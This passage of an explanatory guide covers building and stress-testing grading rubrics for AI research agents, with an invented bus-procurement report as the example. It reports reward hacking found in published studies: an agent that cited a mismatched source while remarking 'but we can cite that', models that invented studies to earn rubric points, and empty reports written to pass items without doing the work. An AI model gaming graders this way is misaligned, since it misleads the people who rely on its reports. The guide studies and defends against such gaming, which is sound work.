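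3. Starting from the final answer, a program moves to each supported statement that mentions it, then to the other names in those statements, and so on. Statements that it can't reach earn nothing, even if they are true and well sourced.

The limit of 20 keeps the agent from citing everything it found. The share of statements that pass all three checks then becomes a bonus for correct answers:

$$\text{reward}=A\,(0.7+0.3\,C)$$

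$A$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. $C$ is the share of statements that passed, divided by the highest share among eight attempts at the same question. A right answer with half the best attempt's share scores 0.85, and any wrong answer scores 0.

The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy, averaged over four search benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
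|---|---|
| None (the model before this training) | 30.3% |
| Right answer only | 28.7% |
| Right answer, with all three checks as a bonus | 36.6% |
| The same without the check on names | 34.3% |
| The same without the check on connections | 31.9% |
| All three checks, with the bonus for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

For a 30-billion-parameter model, the full method beat training with the reward for right answers by 6.0 points. These results come from tests that allowed the agents twice as much text as they had in training. At the training length, the gains were smaller, at 5.1 points for the small model and 2.6 for the large one.

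Without the check on connections, agents learned to satisfy individual statements with names unrelated to the answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test removing the support check, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from checking citations.

They also examined questions that all versions of the large model had answered correctly. Of the roughly ten statements in each question, the agent trained only on right answers documented and connected 4.0 on average, and the agent trained with the checks 5.2. Even when its answer was right, the better agent left about half of the statements undocumented or unconnected.

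In the bus report, a grader could apply the connection check by working backwards from the recommendation. An order for 154 electric buses depends on the winter range and the daily distances, so the rows for those figures count. A paragraph on the history of electric buses earns no credit, even if it is well sourced, because the recommendation doesn't depend on it.

The office can't copy the whole method, because the bonus requires a known right answer. The method's support check is also looser than the one in the bus item. The judge compares each statement with all the cited material, so a claim can pass even if its citation points to the wrong page. Across 164 statements from ten answers, the judge's support verdicts matched a human reviewer's 95.1% of the time.

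In one of the paper's own examples, the agent still cites a source that doesn't match the question. The question describes a spy who accidentally revealed himself to a group of foreign officers. The agent noted that its source mentioned a former acquaintance instead, added "but we can cite that", and cited it. Zhang and colleagues present this answer, which was correct, as an example of rigorous verification.

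Training on short questions also seems to help with reports. On DeepResearch Bench, the large model scored 42.0 when trained with the checks and 39.3 when trained with the reward for right answers alone. Those scores cover comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, but not whether the sources support the claims.

### Evidence behind the rubric itself

To get right-value items for figures it doesn't know, the office can have a second agent research the topic before anyone writes the rubric.

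*DEEPRUBRIC* gathers evidence before it writes the question or the rubric. A model splits a topic into sub-questions, up to three levels deep, and keeps a sub-question only if it finds documents that help answer it. The tree averages about 54 questions. The model selects about five of the most detailed ones, then writes both a single research question that covers them and about seven rubric items. Factual items, 58% of the total, come with supporting documents that the grader sees when it checks the report. The other items, which concern comparison and reasoning, have no documents.

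In the test with planted false facts, evidence-tree rubrics missed fewer than half as many corrupted reports as rubrics written after a search on the finished question. They also gave better results in training. With the same questions and the same amount of training, models trained with evidence-tree rubrics averaged 67.1 on three research benchmarks, compared with 64.8 for rubrics written from the question alone and 63.3 for those written after a search, so adding a search was not enough. But GPT-5.1 had revised nearly all the evidence-tree rubrics. Without that revision the average was 65.6, which reduces the lead over rubrics written from the question alone from 2.3 points to 0.8.

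After longer training, the model averaged 68.3, about the same as the 68.2 scored by DR Tulu, an earlier open model of the same size. The model used about a thirteenth as much computing time for reinforcement learning as DR Tulu did.

Its training reward also included a separate citation score that would be too lenient for a cost report. A claim gets 1 for full support from its source, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim can get 0.5 even if the source contradicts a small part of it, and in the bus report that part could be the price. Full marks for the source's relevance would raise that claim's score to 0.67. Part of the citation score rewards having six different sources and spreading them through the text, much like the office's item on 15 sources.

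*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing question, as a delegator would. An agent takes up to ten search steps to collect the facts a good answer needs and the mistakes answers often contain. A model then turns these notes into yes-or-no items. When GPT-5 did the research and wrote the items, about 27% of them were prohibitions. For the bus report, such an item could forbid presenting the range at 20 °C as the winter range.

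Training on 1,000 questions with GPT-5's rubrics raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 69.9 to 73.7 on ResearchQA and from 39.4 to 43.0 on DeepResearch Bench. The rubrics that came with the questions raised the scores almost as much, to 73.2 and 42.6. The comparison doesn't include rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without research, so it doesn't show how much the research helped.

Mei and colleagues also had the model research and write its own rubrics in each round of training. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down in the fifth. They attribute this to errors that build up because each round's rubrics come from a model the previous round had already distorted. The office won't run such a loop, but it has a similar reason not to let the agent that writes the report also research the rubric,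 since the same mistake could end up in both.

In this method, the grader compares the report with the rubric and doesn't open the report's sources. The items are therefore right-value items rather than evidence-linked ones, and their accuracy depends on the research behind them. *DEEPRUBRIC* drew partly on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which would be a poor source for current battery prices. If the office's research gives €520,000 for a bus and the report gives €480,000, someone should read both sources before marking the report down.

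### From the verdict to the report

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, require the grader to support its verdicts with passages from the text it is grading. Their system, RULERS, has a model convert a human-written rubric into 20 checklist items with rules for the evidence each one needs. The system then locks this version, so the grader uses the same items for every text instead of reinterpreting the rubric each time.

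The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present. There are four types of evidence, shown here with invented bus items:

| Evidence the grader must give | Item it would suit |
|---|---|
| A quoted sentence | States the running cost of an electric bus per km |
| A paragraph, with a quoted sentence from it | Explains how the order follows from the winter range |
| A short statement about the whole text, with sample passages | Uses the same bus model and period throughout |
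| A verdict with low confidence, or a request for human review | Gives advice that councillors could defend in public |

The text's sentences are numbered, and a program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the sentence the grader cites. The system then uses 200 texts with human scores to adjust for a grader that is generally too strict or too lenient.

The next table shows agreement with human scores when GPT-4o-mini was the grader, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. The other methods received the same adjustment.

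| Texts graded | Best other method | RULERS | RULERS without quoted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Summaries | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Short texts written from data | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

RULERS was clearly better on essays and about as good as the best alternative on summaries. With two Llama models as graders, another checklist method did better on summaries. Quoted evidence seems to help a little, but none of the drops in the last column is much larger than its statistical uncertainty.

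Hong and colleagues also gave the system the same rubric in reverse order and in different words. Its agreement with human scores changed little, while methods that gave the grader the original rubric each time tended to vary more. The difference was smaller with short, simple rubrics. They tested this with only one grader, all their graders are older models, and none of the texts was a research report.

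The quotations are probably more useful to the office for auditing verdicts than for making them more accurate. A person who sees "range can fall noticeably in low temperatures" beside a pass on the winter item can spot the mistake in seconds, but the program can't, because the sentence is in the report. The published grading instructions ask for a set number of quotations per broad quality, such as organisation, but the office should require one for every pass. A verdict that something is missing has no passage to quote, so someone has to search the report to confirm it.

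### When a checked source is not enough

A claim can match its source and still be false. The manufacturer's brochure may give a range of 190 km at −10 °C that no bus achieves in service. For figures that decide the recommendation, the item can require two sources, each based on its own measurement. Two news articles based on the same press release would count as one source. No item can catch an error that both measurements share, but a reversal item shows how large an error would change the ranking.

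It is harder to detect when the agent leaves out contrary sources, because the table of sources contains only what the agent chose to use. Citation-aware Rubric Rewards has the same weakness, since its judge receives only material from cited pages. The office could add this item (invented): "The table lists every page the agent opened that gives a different value for a figure in the cost comparison, with the reason the report doesn't use that value." The grader can check the list against the agent's log. Someone else would have to search for contrary pages that the agent never opened.

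A conclusion such as "this city should order 154 electric buses" does not appear in any outside source, so its row should point to the rows it combines, here the winter range and the daily distances, and explain how the conclusion follows from them. The grader checks those rows first, then checks the reasoning as a derivation item. If the recommendation accepts a higher cost in return for lower emissions, a person should judge whether that is the right choice, as in the last row of the evidence types, because no quotation can settle it.

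Agents can also invent quotations. A program can search for the quoted words in a saved copy of the source, as RULERS does with the text it grades. It should ignore spacing and line breaks, which often change when software extracts text from a PDF. The search won't catch a genuine quotation that the agent has cut short. "€480,000 per bus" appears in the tender, but the next words exclude the charger. The office can require the whole sentence, or the whole table row with its headings, and have the grader read the text around it.

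Sometimes the grader can't open the source because it is behind a paywall or the site blocks automated visits. The assistant that checked NeurIPS papers gave full marks to a repository address it couldn't visit. The grader therefore needs a third verdict, "could not check", like the "unclear" in Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool. An item with that verdict earns no points until a person opens the source or the agent finds one that the grader can read. The agent's software can help by automatically saving each page when the agent first opens it, but a copy that the agent typed out itself isn't evidence of what the source says. If a figure exists only in a paid database that the office can't access, no item can verify it.

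## Testing a rubric before relying on it

The transport office can find out whether its rubric rewards an empty report by having a model write one. The model sees the brief and the rubric, and tries to pass every item with as little substance as possible. The office then compares the report's score with that of an honest report written from the brief alone. If the empty report scores as well as the honest one, the rubric is giving points for something other than the work. Unlike the edit test, this test doesn't require a finished answer.

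### A test that takes about an hour

1. Give a model the brief and the rubric. Tell it to earn as many points as it can while leaving out everything it would have to find out, calculate or decide.
2. Give another model, or a new session of the same one, only the brief, and ask for a short, honest report.
3. Grade both reports with the grader and instructions that will be used for the real one.
4. Look at each item that the empty report met. Reword it, replace it or add another until the honest report leads by at least 20 percentage points.
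5. Have a model write a new empty report for the revised rubric, and grade that too. Repeat once if necessary.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes instructions that the office could adapt for the first step. Under these instructions, a model follows the letter of each item, reuses the rubric's words and imitates the requested form. If an item offers a choice, the model takes the option that needs the least knowledge. It must not invent anything, because a made-up price would test whether the grader can spot a false figure rather than whether the item requires any work.

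For the original bus rubric, the empty report might read (invented):

> An electric bus costs between €400,000 and €700,000 to buy and less than €1 per km to run. Range in winter needs careful attention, and charging sites should suit the routes. The main risks are higher costs and technical faults. Electric buses cost more to buy and less to run, so the city should replace its buses wherever the savings justify the price.

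With a summary on top and fifteen links from a web search at the end, it scores 20/20. Even the recommendation passes, since it would agree with almost any cost comparison. The honest report works out the costs and the winter range and gives sound advice, but it has nine sources, one risk and no summary, so it scores 15/20. The office then revises the rubric (all entries invented):

| Original item | Revised item | Empty report | Honest report |
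|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost | States the purchase cost of each option, with a source | 3 → 0 | 3 → 3 |
| Running cost | States the running cost of each option per km, with a source | 3 → 0 | 3 → 3 |
| Range in winter | States how many of the 200 buses drive further on a normal weekday than their range at −10 °C | 2 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| Charging sites | States how many buses each site can charge at once | 2 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
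| At least 15 sources | Removed, because only the empty report met it | 2 → none | 0 → none |
| Executive summary | Unchanged | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Two risks | States how far diesel's running cost would have to rise to make electric cheaper | 2 → 0 | 0 → 2 |
| Supported recommendation | Recommends the option with the lower total in the report's own cost table | 5 → 0 | 5 → 5 |
| **Total** | | **20/20 → 1/18** | **15/20 → 15/18** |

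The fall to 1/18 proves little, because the model wrote that report for the old rubric. A new empty report copies the manufacturers' advertised figures into a table, recommends the option with the lower total, and uses the same table to find the point at which electric becomes cheaper. It scores 14/18, only six percentage points below the honest report.

The office therefore requires the purchase costs to come from a tender or contract, and the running costs from the city's own tariffs and accounts. The honest report had used those sources, so it keeps its points.

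| Rubric (invented example) | Empty report written for it | Honest report |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 75% |
| First revision | 78% | 83% |
| Second revision | 44% | 83% |

The honest report now scores clearly higher than the empty one. Five of the eight points the empty report still gets are for a recommendation that follows from the wrong figures. The office could remove those points by grouping the recommendation with the two cost items.

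### The automated version

Dai and colleagues automated this test for models that train on tasks they write themselves. One model writes a task and its rubric, and a second model learns by answering the task for rubric points. Before that training starts, an attacker writes a useless answer with the rubric in view, and the same model writes an honest answer without it. The attacker's lead is

$$\Delta=s_{\text{useless}}-s_{\text{honest}}$$

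where both scores normally lie between 0 and 1. The rubric passes if $\Delta$ is below −0.20, so the honest answer has to win by more than 0.20. Otherwise a model proposes changes. A new requirement stays only if the honest answer meets it and the useless one doesn't. A new penalty stays only if it applies to the useless answer and not to the honest one. The model can also rewrite the task, which helps when anyone could guess the answer. A new attack then tests the revised version. After at most two rounds, the task goes into training even if the attacker still wins.

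Dai and colleagues classify nearly 99% of the model-written rubrics as hackable. A rubric counts as hackable even if the honest answer beats the useless one by 0.19, so the 99% isn't the share of cases the useless answer won. A rubric can also fail if the honest answer scores below 0.15 or above 0.92, and they don't say whether the 99% includes such cases.

Near misses can't explain most of the 99% figure, however. In one run, the system rewrote 2,796 rubrics that the attacker had beaten. The honest answer had been ahead on only 0.1% of them, and the useless answer had led by an average of 0.43, even though the grader was told not to give credit for merely addressing a topic. But these rubrics had only two to four positive items each, so one undeserved credit could decide the result. The 99% may not apply to a long rubric written by experts.

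The repairs reduced the attacker's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01. The honest answer was then ahead on 33% of the rewritten rubrics but reached the 0.20 margin on only 22%. A delegator's rubric will therefore usually still fall short of that margin after two rounds.

Training on the repaired rubrics produced better models. On HealthBench Professional, the full system scored 10.9 points higher than the baseline with a 9-billion-parameter model and 12.4 points higher with a 27-billion-parameter model. The baseline also trained on model-written tasks, but with fixed instructions for writing them and no attacker. Without the benchmark's length adjustment, the gains were still 11.0 and 10.4 points.

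Most of the smaller model's gain came from another part of the system, which kept revising the instructions for writing tasks and rubrics. A version with those revisions but no attacker scored 8.2 points above the baseline, so the attacks added only 2.7, which could be partly chance. The full system's gain was very uneven. Scores on writing tasks such as discharge summaries and referral letters rose from 0.199 to 0.590, while consultations and research rose by half a point each. Dai and colleagues explain that documents like the summaries and letters have a fixed form, and a model-written rubric tends to give points for producing it. A model-written rubric for a report to a city council could easily do the same.

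### What models in training exploited

Dai and colleagues looked for failures that occur in ordinary training, without an attacker writing useless answers. They collected 12,147 pairs of answers that models wrote while training on medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks. In each pair, the answer with the highest rubric score had lost to a lower-scoring one when a judge compared them without the rubric. A language model then sorted the pairs by the cause of the disagreement.

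| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No item penalises a serious fault | 33% | A market report treats the whole market as the firm's own revenue, yet scores 0.68 against 0.32 for the better report |
| An item is loosely worded | 29% | Two equivalent medical notes score 1.00 and 0.68 because one uses a synonym for the item's term |
| The rubric was not at fault | 17% | In a tax case, the judge preferred an answer with a wrong threshold to one with correct figures |
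| An item contains a wrong or outdated answer, or allows only one of several valid ones | 14% | An item uses an old tax rate, and the answer with the current rate loses points |
| An item asks for evidence that the grader can't check | 6% | Asked for studies that don't exist, an answer that invents them scores 0.69, and one that admits there are none scores 0.14 |
| No item asks for something essential | 1% | A rubric covers the first steps of a calculation but not the decision that depends on it |

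The last row may understate how much missing requirements matter, because the model assigned each pair to the first cause that applied and considered missing requirements last. If an answer contained an unpenalised error and also left out something essential, it counted only towards the first row. The split between the two largest groups, 33% and 29%, is also uncertain, because the model named the other group as its second choice for about two-thirds of the pairs in each. About four-fifths of the items that the system added in one run were requirements, because requiring the correct statement often fixes an item that had given credit for a vague statement.

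The shares also depend on the kind of task. For tasks modelled on the professional reports in ProfBench, wrong or disputable answers in the rubric were the largest group, at 32%. Those rubrics were often short lists of figures that a model had calculated and never checked. This is another reason to check any values an agent researches for the office's rubric.

The table also shows a weakness in the empty-report test. An empty report leaves things out, but in a third of the real cases the answer added something wrong. The office can test for this with a second attack that plants one serious error in the honest report. If the error is again an outdated diesel price, this time from the city's own old accounts, the report still scores 83%.

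### Attacks that contain errors

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole method on attacks of this second kind. The attacker writes a complete answer that passes every rubric item but fails the task, then describes the fault. For a question about the capital of France, the answer might correctly name Paris but place it in Asia. A separate judge decides whether the fault is real and serious. The judge sees the task, the answer and the alleged fault, but not the rubric or the score. Another model then makes the smallest change to the rubric that catches the fault, and a reviewer rejects changes that would exclude valid answers. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

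In tests on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score in 77.1% of cases, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The average number of items barely grew, so the gain came mainly from better items. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults and didn't write the bad answer. Asking a model to criticise a rubric is this weaker method, so a delegator would do better to have the model write a bad report.

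*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) also has a model write deliberately weak answers. A reviewer who sees only the task and the answer lists the answer's faults, and any fault the rubric doesn't cover becomes a new item. The system later removes items that a weaker model's answers meet clearly more often than a stronger model's. The office's item on 15 sources would be a candidate for removal.

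Tkachenko and colleagues measured the quality of their generated rubrics by using them to rank answers from eight models and comparing the rankings with those from expert rubrics. The rank correlation was 0.364 for the selected first draft, 0.408 after one round of revision and 0.428 after two, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. In the first round, checking the draft against the task's explicit requirements did not improve the correlation. Adding items based on weak answers raised it the most, from 0.362 to 0.388. Even 0.428 is a modest correlation, and the researchers recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics.

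*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) attacks individual items in general rubrics meant for many different tasks. An attack succeeds if the attacker's answer scores at least 7 out of 10 on the item and a verifier, without seeing the score or the attacker's strategy, confirms that the answer violates the item's purpose. Repairs such as adding clauses on what earns no credit reduced the success rate from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between graders hardly changed (Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.531 to 0.519). The repaired rubrics were no better at predicting which of two answers people preferred, so a rubric needs separate tests for resistance to attack and for how well it grades ordinary answers.

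Agreement between graders didn't predict resistance to attacks either. Of the rubric sources they compared, the one with the lowest agreement, 0.319, also had the lowest attack success rate, 29.7%. They also found that specific items can give an attacker a precise target. Their remedy is to close the loophole instead of making the item vaguer, much as the rewritten winter item does with its note on what does not count.

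| Method | Who writes the attack | Who confirms that the answer is bad | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | A model that sees the rubric and leaves out all substance | Nobody before training, when only the two scores are compared | Scores of models trained on the rubrics: up 10.9 and 12.4 points |
| Yang and colleagues | A model that sees the rubric and must pass every item | A judge who sees neither rubric nor score | Picking the better of two answers: 70.1% to 77.1% |
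| Tkachenko and colleagues | The model that writes the rubric | A reviewer who sees only the task and the answer | Correlation with expert rubrics: 0.364 to 0.428 |
| Roy and colleagues | A model that targets one item | A verifier who doesn't know the score or strategy | Successful attacks: 46.4% to 36.0% |

The confirmation step is less independent than it appears in the table. In Yang and colleagues' method, the attacker and the judge run on the same model, so they may miss the same problems. When Roy and colleagues compared their verifier with three human annotators, a majority of the annotators agreed with only 72.7% of the exploits it had confirmed. The office can get a better check by reading both reports itself, which takes a few minutes if they are short.

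### When the repaired rubric is still wrong

The test can be no better than the honest report. In the bus example, neither report stated how many buses each site could charge at once, so both failed the item requiring that number. The rule that Dai and colleagues use would drop the item because it doesn't separate the two reports. The office should keep it, since it can't order buses without knowing whether it can charge them. If both reports fail an item, someone has to decide whether the item is unnecessary or the honest report is poor.

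New items can also reject good work. The requirement that purchase costs come from a tender or contract would fail a report that used a binding quote from the manufacturer for this city's order. When Yang and colleagues had the attacker only describe faults and repaired the rubric without confirming them, accuracy on one set of difficult chat questions fell from 74.7% to 69.1%. They suspect that the repairs penalised valid answers. The office can check for this by asking a different agent for a second honest report and looking at every item that report fails. Any item that rejected a legitimate alternative approach needs rewording.

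A repaired rubric usually still has loopholes. When Dai and colleagues attacked rubrics again after a first repair during training, they found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. Each further round of repair takes time and adds restrictions, so at some point the time is better spent reading the real report.

An attacker also finds only the gaps it has the information to look for. Suppose the batteries need replacing after eight years, but the model lacks this fact. It won't deliberately leave the replacement cost out of the empty report, and the honest report may omit it too. The honest report then wins by 39 points under a rubric that ignores a major expense. A depot manager who reads the rubric for ten minutes might notice the missing cost.

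## Deciding how much of the rubric the agent sees

Once the transport office has tested its rubric, it has to decide whether to send the rubric to the agent with the brief. An agent that reads "states how many buses each site can charge at once" will look for the number. Without that item, it may write a page on charging and leave the number out, as a model did when it wrote the honest report from the brief alone. But an agent that reads "names two risks" also learns that a third, more serious risk would add nothing to its score.

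Showing the agent the rubric does the most harm when an item checks only whether something is present, because the agent can add it without doing the work behind it. If the agent knows instead that the grader will compare its count of long-distance buses with the route data, it still has to count them.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the agent receives | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
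| Full disclosure | The brief, every item and the weights | It knows every requirement | It can write to each item and neglect everything else |
| Aims only | The brief and the decision that the report has to support | It has to work out what the decision requires | It may choose a different period or definition from the one the office needs |
| Some items held back | The brief and most of the items | The hidden items test whether the work is good beyond the list | It may miss something it could easily have supplied |
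| Questions afterwards | The brief and the rubric, then new questions about the finished report | It can't write to questions it hasn't seen | Someone has to write the questions and check the answers |

If the office holds some items back, it can compare how the report does on the disclosed and hidden items. If a report meets all five disclosed items but only one of three hidden ones, the agent may have written it just to satisfy the items it saw. The hidden items may also just be harder, so the office should pick them at random from items that follow from the brief.

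A follow-up question might be, "If the range at −10 °C were 170 km, how many electric buses should the city order?" The agent should answer from the report and its working files, without searching again. A good answer shows that the files contain the daily distances, but the agent may have done the calculation only after being asked. The office learns more from a vague answer, which suggests that the agent may never have done the calculation behind the report.

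An agent that sees the full rubric can also be told how to use it. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), the prompt for medical questions tells the model to draft its normal answer first, then "skim the rubrics as an optional self-check". It warns that the items may be wrong and tells the model to ignore any that conflict with good medical practice. The office could adapt this by asking the agent to report any item it considers mistaken instead of silently complying.

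### Revising with the rubric in view

Few experiments compare the gain in rubric score with an independent measure. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), a model revised 23 college application essays over five rounds. The same model judged them, and it had the rubric in both roles. Human readers then scored the essays. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models each wrote a data analysis and revised it twice. In one version, the writer received a score and comment on each of 26 items and a report on which programs had run, and in the other it received neither. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026), a small model revised medical answers using a list of edits that another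 model wrote with or without a rubric.

| Experiment | Result on the rubric | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | The model judge's scores rose, then levelled off | Human scores stalled and fell in the last round |
| Alexander | 78% with feedback, 74% without | 79% of the projects ran with feedback, 80% without |
| Chen and colleagues | +15.2 points with the physicians' rubric, +5.5 with none | None |

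In Alexander's experiment, most of the improvement came from having another chance to work on the project. Feedback on the items added four points to the score but didn't make the projects more likely to run. The two measures cover slightly different groups, since the 78% and 74% leave out one of the seven writers. A project that runs can also contain a poor analysis. Results varied widely between writers. With feedback, the number of DeepSeek's projects that ran rose from 11 to 20 out of 21, while Gemini's fell from 17 to 12.

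The human readers in Pan and colleagues' study used the same rubric as the model, so their scores were a check on the model's judgement but not on the rubric. They agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their scores for depth, detail and style levelled off or fell. The gap between model and human scores was smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, and both models are now old. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. An office that lets an agent revise its report should therefore grade the last draft in a new session, without the earlier drafts and comments.

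Chen and colleagues scored every revision with the physicians' rubric, so the 15.2 points include whatever an answer gains by following the rubric used to grade it. Their result with a different rubric, written by a model, is more informative. Revising with that rubric raised the score by 9.2 points, 3.7 more than revising with none. It overlapped with the physicians' rubric but wasn't used for grading, so some of the benefit carried over to requirements that someone else had chosen.

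Criteria can also help on tasks whose answers can be checked. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) reports that a small model reasoned better, including on competition mathematics, when its prompt contained criteria it had written itself. Nobody graded the model on those criteria, so it had no incentive to tailor its answers to them.

None of these experiments had a reader who hadn't seen the rubric compare research reports written with and without it. They also don't test rubric items withheld from the agent or follow-up questions. The office could make the comparison on a small scale by commissioning both versions of a report and giving them to such a reader.

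### Hiding random items during training

There is better evidence on hiding items from a model while it trains. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, left a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step:

$$\text{reward}=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,w_i\,g_i}{\sum_i m_i\,w_i}$$

The weights $w_i$ and verdicts $g_i$ are the same as in the usual score, and $m_i$ is 1 if item $i$ counts at this step and 0 if not. All answers to one question get the same selection of items, so their scores stay comparable. The selection changes at the next step, so a stock phrase that satisfies "well organised" earns points only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many respects gains from almost any selection.

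The training grader was GPT-4o-mini, and the stronger grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every 20 training steps, both graded the model's answers to new questions, using complete rubrics that the model had not trained on. The table shows average scores, in percent, for an 8-billion-parameter model late in training. The gap is the training grader's score minus the stronger grader's.

| Share of items hidden | Medicine: stronger grader | Medicine: gap | Science: stronger grader | Science: gap |
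|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Hiding items narrowed the gap but left most of it. With half the items hidden, the best score each model reached during training rose only slightly, from 31.2 to 31.5 in medicine and from 67.5 to 69.8 in science. Hiding items mainly slowed the decline after that peak. A developer who could afford the stronger grader and stopped training at the peak would gain much less from it.

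In science, the improvement was largest on items that required analysis. After the 600 steps, the stronger grader accepted 41.9% of comparison items for the model trained on full rubrics and 55.9% for the model trained with half the items hidden. For items that asked for examples, the figures were 59.5% and 63.4%.

Hiding about 60% of the items made the medical model slightly worse than hiding none, probably because the remaining items no longer covered everything that mattered. Hiding an item also does little if a near-copy of it still counts. If three items express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. When Yang and colleagues grouped such items and hid them together, the stronger grader's score rose by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Similarly, the office gains nothing by holding back the item on winter range if a disclosed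 item requires the number of buses that can't finish their routes in January.

Nearly all the results come from single training runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters. At the smallest size, the gap in medicine grew slightly. Yang and colleagues also hid items only from the reward, not from a prompt, and the model went through hundreds of different selections. An agent that writes one report sees only one selection, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the office would gain by holding back three items.

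### Changing the items as the agent changes

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent with rubrics that keep changing. Before training, a model searches the web for each question and writes some permanent items. At every training step it reads several of the agent's answers and the searches behind them, then writes two kinds of new item:

- Positive items reward a strength or a useful fact that appears in the answers but not yet in the rubric.
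- Penalty items target bad habits. For example, the agent might copy passages word for word from its sources so that its citations always match.

A program then drops any changing item on which all the answers score the same, and keeps a limited number of those with the largest differences in score. The rubric's author has an advantage over the agent because it can compare several answers to the same question and use what was found in all the searches behind them.

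Across four benchmarks, the finished agent averaged 65.6, up from 53.9 before this stage of training. Most of that gain didn't depend on changing the items. In a separate comparison, an agent trained with only the permanent items scored up to 2 points lower, though the difference grew as training went on. The four benchmarks use rubrics that people wrote or checked, so the gain isn't limited to the training items. But Shao and colleagues didn't measure the gap between the training grader and a stronger one.

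Yang and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about keeping the items on which answers differ most. They tested a method that gives such items more weight, and late in training it scored 27.0 in medicine, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. They suspect the method concentrates on the items the model is learning to exploit. Shao and colleagues' method did help, but they also added new items and penalties, which may explain why.

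Rewriting a rubric in response to the model being trained doesn't always work. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a strong model repeatedly rewrote a weaker grader's rubric during training. This recovered up to 35% of the performance gap for Qwen3-8B, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 it did no better than a basic grading prompt. The researchers think a grader's judgement becomes harder to correct through instructions once a model has trained against it.

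An office that regularly commissions reports could use the procedure without training a model. After each report, someone would add an item for any fault the rubric missed and remove items that every report meets easily. Must-pass items should stay even if every report so far has met them, because a later one may not.

### What teachers found

Teachers have argued for decades about whether to show students the marking criteria. In *Transparency in Assessment*, Jönsson and Prins write that research has shown that explicit criteria can improve students' performance, reduce their anxiety and help them regulate their own learning, but that the practice remains contested.

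In *Assessment as learning?*, Torrance (2007) studied academic and vocational courses, workplace training and adult education in Britain's post-secondary sector. Clear criteria supported coaching, practice and feedback, which raised achievement. But Torrance found that "such transparency encourages instrumentalism", and concluded that assessment had come to dominate the courses, with "'criteria compliance' replacing 'learning'".

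The objection only partly applies to the bus report, because the office wants a sound recommendation and doesn't mind if the agent learns nothing from writing it. Compliance becomes a problem when the agent can meet the criteria without producing a sound recommendation. *Learning oriented assessment* (2007) answers the objection for the classroom by arguing that working towards a task is itself learning when "assessment tasks embody the desired learning outcomes". For the office, the equivalent would be a rubric whose items the agent can meet only by doing the analysis. Such items are easier to write for the cost comparison than for a question such as whether councillors could defend the advice in public.

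Another argument from education supports explaining the aim even when the agent gets the full list. *Formative Assessment and Design of Instructional Systems* argues that students must learn to judge quality for themselves, and that courses that don't give them this experience set "artificial but potentially removable performance ceilings". An agent that works only from a list has a similar ceiling, because it isn't told to look for what the list's author forgot. If it knows that the council will use the report to place an order, it has a reason to mention a delivery delay that no item covers.

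### When a hidden requirement is fair

Rejecting a report for failing a hidden requirement is defensible only if the requirement follows from the stated aim. When it doesn't, a consulting firm that produced the report with an agent loses its fee over something it had no way of knowing. If the office runs the agent itself, nobody is cheated, but the office pays for another draft and learns nothing about how good the first one was.

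Take two items from the bus rubric (all figures invented). The brief asks which option costs less in total.

The office has to disclose the item **"Compares the costs over 12 years."** It uses 12 years because its budget does, but the brief doesn't mention that period. In the earlier cost table, diesel is €14,000 cheaper over 12 years. Over 15 years, with the same yearly distance, an electric bus costs €750,000 and a diesel bus €790,000, so electric is €40,000 cheaper. An agent that chose 15 years could do everything right and still recommend the opposite.

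**"Includes the cost of replacing the batteries if they wear out during the period."** Suppose the batteries last eight years and a new set costs €30,000. An agent asked for the total cost over 12 years should find out what needs replacing in that time, so the office can withhold this item from the agent and still reject a report that fails it. If the brief had asked only for the purchase price, the item would be unfair.

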